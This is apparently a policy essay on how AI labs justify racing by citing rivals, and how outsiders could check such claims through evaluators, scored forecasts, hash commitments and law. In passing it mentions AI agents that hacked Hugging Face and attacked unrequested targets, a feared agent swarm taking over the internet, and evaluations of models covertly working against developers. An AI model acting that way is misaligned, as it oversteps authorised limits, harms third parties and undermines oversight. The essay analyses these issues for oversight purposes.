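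People also tend to use the argument well beyond decisions where a few months might matter. Transformer reports that in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Many safety rules would hardly slow a lab. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* discusses proposals that would make labs publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks, and tell the government if they could. Complying would cost very little compared with a training run. Even someone who believes that every month counts would need to show that a particular rule would delay a lab by a month.

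### What Amodei's plan assumes about the lead

In his September essay, Amodei proposed slowing down without giving up the lead, for two reasons. AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had sped up progress, and the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

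Under his three-step plan, labs would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, labs in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. He doesn't want to halt training. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination could provide time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead.

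An extra year or two is large compared with a lead that he later estimated at rarely more than six to 12 months. Suppose American labs are 12 months from a critical capability at full speed. Slowing to half speed would make that 24 months. If Chinese labs stay 6.5 months behind the original American schedule, they get there after 18.5 months, 5.5 months before the US. But they can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. If having no one to follow puts them 13.5 months behind the original schedule instead, they get there after 25.5 months, 1.5 months after the US.

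If ChinaTalk's estimate is right, the US could just about keep its lead after one extra year, but not after two unless China also slows or its progress becomes harder. According to Kumari, Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants tighter chip controls and stronger protection against model theft and distillation, and his plan depends on these measures.

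It also needs American rivals to cooperate, because they are much closer than China. Sam Altman endorsed the idea of pacing in September, but according to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Those releases came before Anthropic announced its delay, so they don't show how Google would respond to it, but they give little sign that the industry was slowing down together.

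Amodei also believes that Anthropic can do more for safety when it is ahead. In a footnote to his November sequel, he concedes that a lab that is behind can still pull others towards good practices to some extent. If so, the claim that a lab must stay ahead to make AI safe needs more support than Amodei gives it. thezvi also objects that racing to set an example makes others race as well.

### Lab A's release

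Lab A's own estimates undermine the premise that going faster keeps it ahead. Lab A estimated a 70% chance that Lab B would match its model within six months if Lab A held the model back, and an 80% chance if Lab A released it now. Releasing the model would bring in revenue and might help pay for the next one, but it would not improve the current model, and it would let Lab B learn from it.

Lab A doesn't know whether Lab B would slow down. If Lab B has an untested model of its own, Lab A's release could push it to ship early, which would help cause the event Lab A predicted. The rumour about Anthropic's chatbot seems to have pushed OpenAI to ship early.

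It is also hard to see how Lab A is using its lead for safety when it plans to skip four months of safety testing. The lab could answer that the revenue will fund better research later, but it would have to say which research and when.

Lab A said that waiting reduces harm only while no equal model is on the market. Testing would take four months, but Lab A's forecast for Lab B covers six, so the forecast could be correct even if Lab B released an equal model two months after testing had finished. If Lab B were certain to release an equal model within six months, and equally likely to do so on any day, an average of 2.7 of the four months of testing would still pass with no equal model on the market. The average would be 3.1 months if the probability of release within six months were 70%, as Lab A estimates, and 3.5 months if it were 40%, Lab A's threshold.

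The secret evidence therefore matters much less than Lab A suggested. Raising the probability from 40% to 70% shortens the useful wait by less than half a month, which is a poor reason to give up all four months. In its decision record, Lab A treats 40% as the point where its choice should change, but the reason it gave doesn't support that number.

A different claim could support a release. If Lab B were two weeks from launching an equally good hacking model with weak safeguards, a four-month delay by Lab A would keep such a model off the market for only two weeks. Releasing Lab A's model now would let companies use it to find and fix their weaknesses before Lab B's launch. Even then, Lab A could give the model only to the people fixing those weaknesses, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and keep testing it before selling it to everyone else.

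## How a claim could be checked without publishing secrets

Lab A won't name its engineer or describe Lab B's training method in public. It could still show its evidence to someone who would report on it, or put something on record now that outsiders can test later. The main ways of doing this differ in who sees the evidence and what the public gets out of it:

| Procedure | Who sees the evidence | What the public can learn |
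|---|---|---|
| External review | A few outsiders, in confidence | How well the evidence supports the claim |
| Evaluators embedded in several labs | The evaluators, who can test unreleased models themselves | Which lab is ahead, if the labs allow it |
| Government briefing | Officials | The government's own assessment |
| Scored forecasts | Nobody outside the lab | How far to trust the lab's probabilities |
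| Sealed file | Nobody at first, then everyone | What the lab had on file at an earlier date |

### External review

METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims about its own models show how an outside group can check a claim without publishing secrets. For a review of Anthropic's first report on sabotage by its models, METR (2025) received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and gave its opinion of each redaction.

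A review is most useful when it judges the claim and the evidence separately. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought too small, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim on that evidence alone, but was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests.

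A reviewer could treat Lab A's claim the same way. If Lab B is Chinese, an outsider would start at 17%, and reaching Lab A's 70% would take evidence about 11 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The reviewer could say whether the engineer's account is that strong without repeating any of it. The reviewer would need to know when the engineer left Lab B, whether they saw test results or only heard about them, and what Lab A's other recruits from Lab B think. The engineer should describe their access rather than Lab B's method, because sharing the method could breach their duty of confidentiality and leave the reviewer holding a trade secret.

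The reviewer can still reach the wrong conclusion, since Lab A chooses the documents and Lab B isn't there to respond. Publishing a list of everything the reviewer requested but didn't receive would help. The review also takes experts' time, and a reviewer that holds several labs' secrets becomes a target for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

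Nobody seems to have used this method on a claim about a rival. None of the reviews METR had listed by 5 November has a title about such a claim. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's August risk report covered the marginal risk of its models given that other developers exist. But METR's two reviews of that report deal with automated research and misalignment.

### Evaluators inside several labs

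On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic with the same access as employees. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. So far Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise.

Accenture was an odd choice for Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays the consultancy for the work and already ran a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the lab.

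The arrangement with METR is better. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk staff. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Redactions can still remove a lot, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research.

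OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms come from the company, from the evaluators' own announcements, chiefly Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers (six people, four months) | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview and can request redactions |
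| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | That run only, at first |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good (six weeks from early December) | OpenAI approves its staff and access; it cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

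Transluce writes that its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold information from Apollo just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

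METR now has a role at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle run the same test on each company's best unreleased model and publish only which scored higher. That would be far better evidence than a rumour from a former employee. The labs have already done something similar. In August 2025, PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reported that they had tested each other's public models, relaxing some safeguards for the purpose. But both had released newer models by the time they published the results.

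None of the terms above gives METR the job of comparing labs, and if OpenAI applied the same rule to METR as to Transluce, METR couldn't publish the answer. A lab could also hand over its second-best model. The test might mislead, since results often reveal little about how a model behaves elsewhere, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). And a published ranking might make the race more dangerous, as the models of racing teams suggest.

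*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This delay is sensible for a security flaw. But if assessors find that a rival isn't close, Lab A could release its model before they publish that finding.

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an employee who thinks their lab is exaggerating a rival's progress now has a reason not to tell an evaluator.

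No Chinese lab takes part in either scheme, which is their biggest gap. Embedded evaluators could therefore test Lab A's claim about Lab B only if Lab B were American, and the secret evidence matters least in that case.

### Briefing a government

Governments have a better chance of checking claims about China. A lab can brief officials, who can then compare its account with their own intelligence and publish a conclusion in their own name. Some of the arrangements this would need already exist. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* describes the company's voluntary agreements with both testing bodies, which also publish assessments of Chinese models.

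The lab gives up little in the briefing, but the public may not learn much from it. The American agencies, for example, gave only vague figures in their advisory on distillation. Such statements would be more useful if they followed ICD 203, a written standard for US intelligence analysts. It ties words to probabilities, so that "likely" means 55% to 80% and "roughly even chance" means 45% to 55%, and it calls for analysts to describe how good their sources are. An official finding that Lab B was "likely" to match Lab A by September would support Lab A's 70%.

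This method fails most easily through repetition. Lab A might tell officials about its engineer, then cite the government when they repeat the story. The claim would then seem to have two sources, although both rely on the same nervous engineer. Officials should therefore say which of their conclusions don't depend on what the lab told them. They may also want the claim to be true if their own policy is to win a race.

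### Scoring forecasts

If a lab publishes dated probabilities, anyone can score them without seeing the evidence. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if Lab B releases a matching model and 0.49 if it doesn't. If 70% is the true probability, a lab that says so can expect a score of 0.21 on average. A lab that says 90% to sound more urgent can expect 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%.

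This rule rewards honest forecasts, but the difference shows only over many of them. Suppose the events to which a lab gives a 70% chance happen only half the time. The lab would still have a 17% chance of getting at least seven out of ten forecasts right, and about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 out of 20. A lab could reach 20 forecasts fairly soon by covering several rivals on several tests, though the results would be less informative if the rivals' scores tended to rise and fall together. An outsider should choose the questions, or the lab will pick easy ones.

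Lab A gave a 70% probability if it waited and 80% if it released, and its decision depended on the 70%. Once it releases, outsiders can score only the 80%. If a lab never waits, outsiders can never score the forecasts it used to justify releasing.

### A sealed file

A lab can also publish a document's cryptographic hash, which commits the lab to the document without revealing it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to write another file that produces it.

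Suppose Lab A writes this on 1 March 2027:

> An engineer who left Lab B in January told us that Lab B had an internal model that scored 57% on Test T. Lab B planned to release an improved version in August. We have no second source.

Lab A adds 40 random characters to the end of the file. Without them, Lab B could hash every likely version of the text until one matched. Lab A then prints the hash in a newspaper, so that it can't backdate the hash, and releases the file on 1 September. Anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the printed hash.

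If the strings match, Lab A had exactly this text on file by 1 March. The match doesn't show that the text is true, because Lab A could have invented the engineer, or the engineer could have been wrong. Even a release in August proves little, because outsiders can often guess a release date from a lab's past schedule. A detail that was hard to guess is more persuasive. If Lab B later publishes a history of its model that shows a score of 57% in January, Lab A probably had a real source.

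Lab A could also cheat by sealing six files, each naming a different month from April to September as Lab B's release month. If Lab B releases in any of those months, Lab A can open the correct file and keep quiet about the rest. To prevent this, Lab A should number its sealed files publicly and give copies to an independent custodian with instructions to open all of them on a set date. If Lab A wants to reveal the forecast but keep the engineer's identity sealed, it can hash each passage separately. A hash can't show whether the evidence supports what the file says, but a reviewer could check that before Lab A seals it.

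Lawyers might object to opening this file, since it would show that Lab A held Lab B's confidential information in March. Sealing works better when the evidence comes from a lab's own logs. For example, while Anthropic was watching MiniMax's distillation campaign, it could have sealed a prediction about MiniMax's next model with little effort.

### What the law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier model developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their own models or how they manage it. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year also may not mislead people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

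The law doesn't directly cover a claim like "Lab B will match us within six months," because the claim isn't about Lab A's risks. It might apply indirectly if Lab A writes that its release adds little risk because Lab B has an equal model. That is a statement about Lab A's own model, and it could be misleading if the claim about Lab B is false. The same goes for a large lab that says it followed its framework because it had no significant lead, though this is uncertain for Anthropic because in December 2025 it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In either case, the good-faith exemption would probably protect a lab that had reasonable grounds to believe its engineer.

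California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the case as concerning 80 incidents involving OpenAI's own systems, not its statements about rivals. New York's RAISE Act also focuses mainly on a developer's own models. The EU's AI Act is broader in one way, since regulators can fine a company for giving misleading information on any subject, but only if the company gave it in reply to a formal request.

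Knowingly making a materially false statement to a US government agency is a federal crime, even if the statement is about a rival. The rule is narrower for statements to Congress. Prosecutors would have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false, which is hard when the speaker was relying on rumors. The Lanham Act lets a company sue a competitor for misrepresenting its products, but only in commercial advertising or promotion, which would seldom include an essay about why a lab didn't pause development.

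Securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe its competitive conditions and main risks in its prospectus where they are material. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false statement in the registration filing, or over a missing fact that makes the filing misleading. They don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them.

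Opinions can also break this rule. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the opinion's basis. Anthropic did give a basis when it told investors that it had met its research-automation threshold. If it wrote "we believe no competitor is within a year of us", investors could fairly assume that the belief rested on more than gossip. A warning can also mislead if it presents a fact as a possibility, as when a lab writes that rivals "may" copy its models although its logs show that they already have. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a similar complaint against Google's parent company, Alphabet.

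The Securities and Exchange Commission's staff can provide a modest form of external review by privately asking a company to support a claim in its filing, such as that it leads its market. But the rules behind this review protect investors, and a claim that a lab makes only to reporters or regulators may never appear in a prospectus.

Competition law doesn't stop Lab A from showing its own evidence to an independent reviewer. The legal risk comes from exchanging information with competitors. American courts ask whether an exchange is likely to harm competition, and they worry most about information that is recent, specific, secret and about future plans, such as Lab B's release date. Public test scores are safe to share. The antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to be a problem, which should cover many technical details of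 the fake accounts used for distillation. An agreement to delay releases is much riskier because it limits what customers can buy.

A former antitrust rule for American hospitals gives some idea of how labs could be compared safely. Until 2023, the antitrust agencies would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five providers, none of which supplied more than a quarter of it. A METR comparison of two labs' unreleased models would meet only the first condition. METR could keep each lab's score from the other and publish the results once both models were on sale, but by then the release decision would already have been made. Reporting to a government body first would avoid that delay.

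### What a lab should publish

A lab that cites a rival to justify a decision can give the following without exposing its source:

- The claim, with a named rival, a measurable capability and a deadline.
- The lab's confidence in the claim, as a probability.
- The type of source, such as a former employee, a supplier or the lab's own logs, with the age of the information and whether anyone has confirmed it independently.
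- The decision that depends on the claim, and how low the probability would have to be for the lab to decide differently.
- The date on which the lab will report what happened and review the decision.
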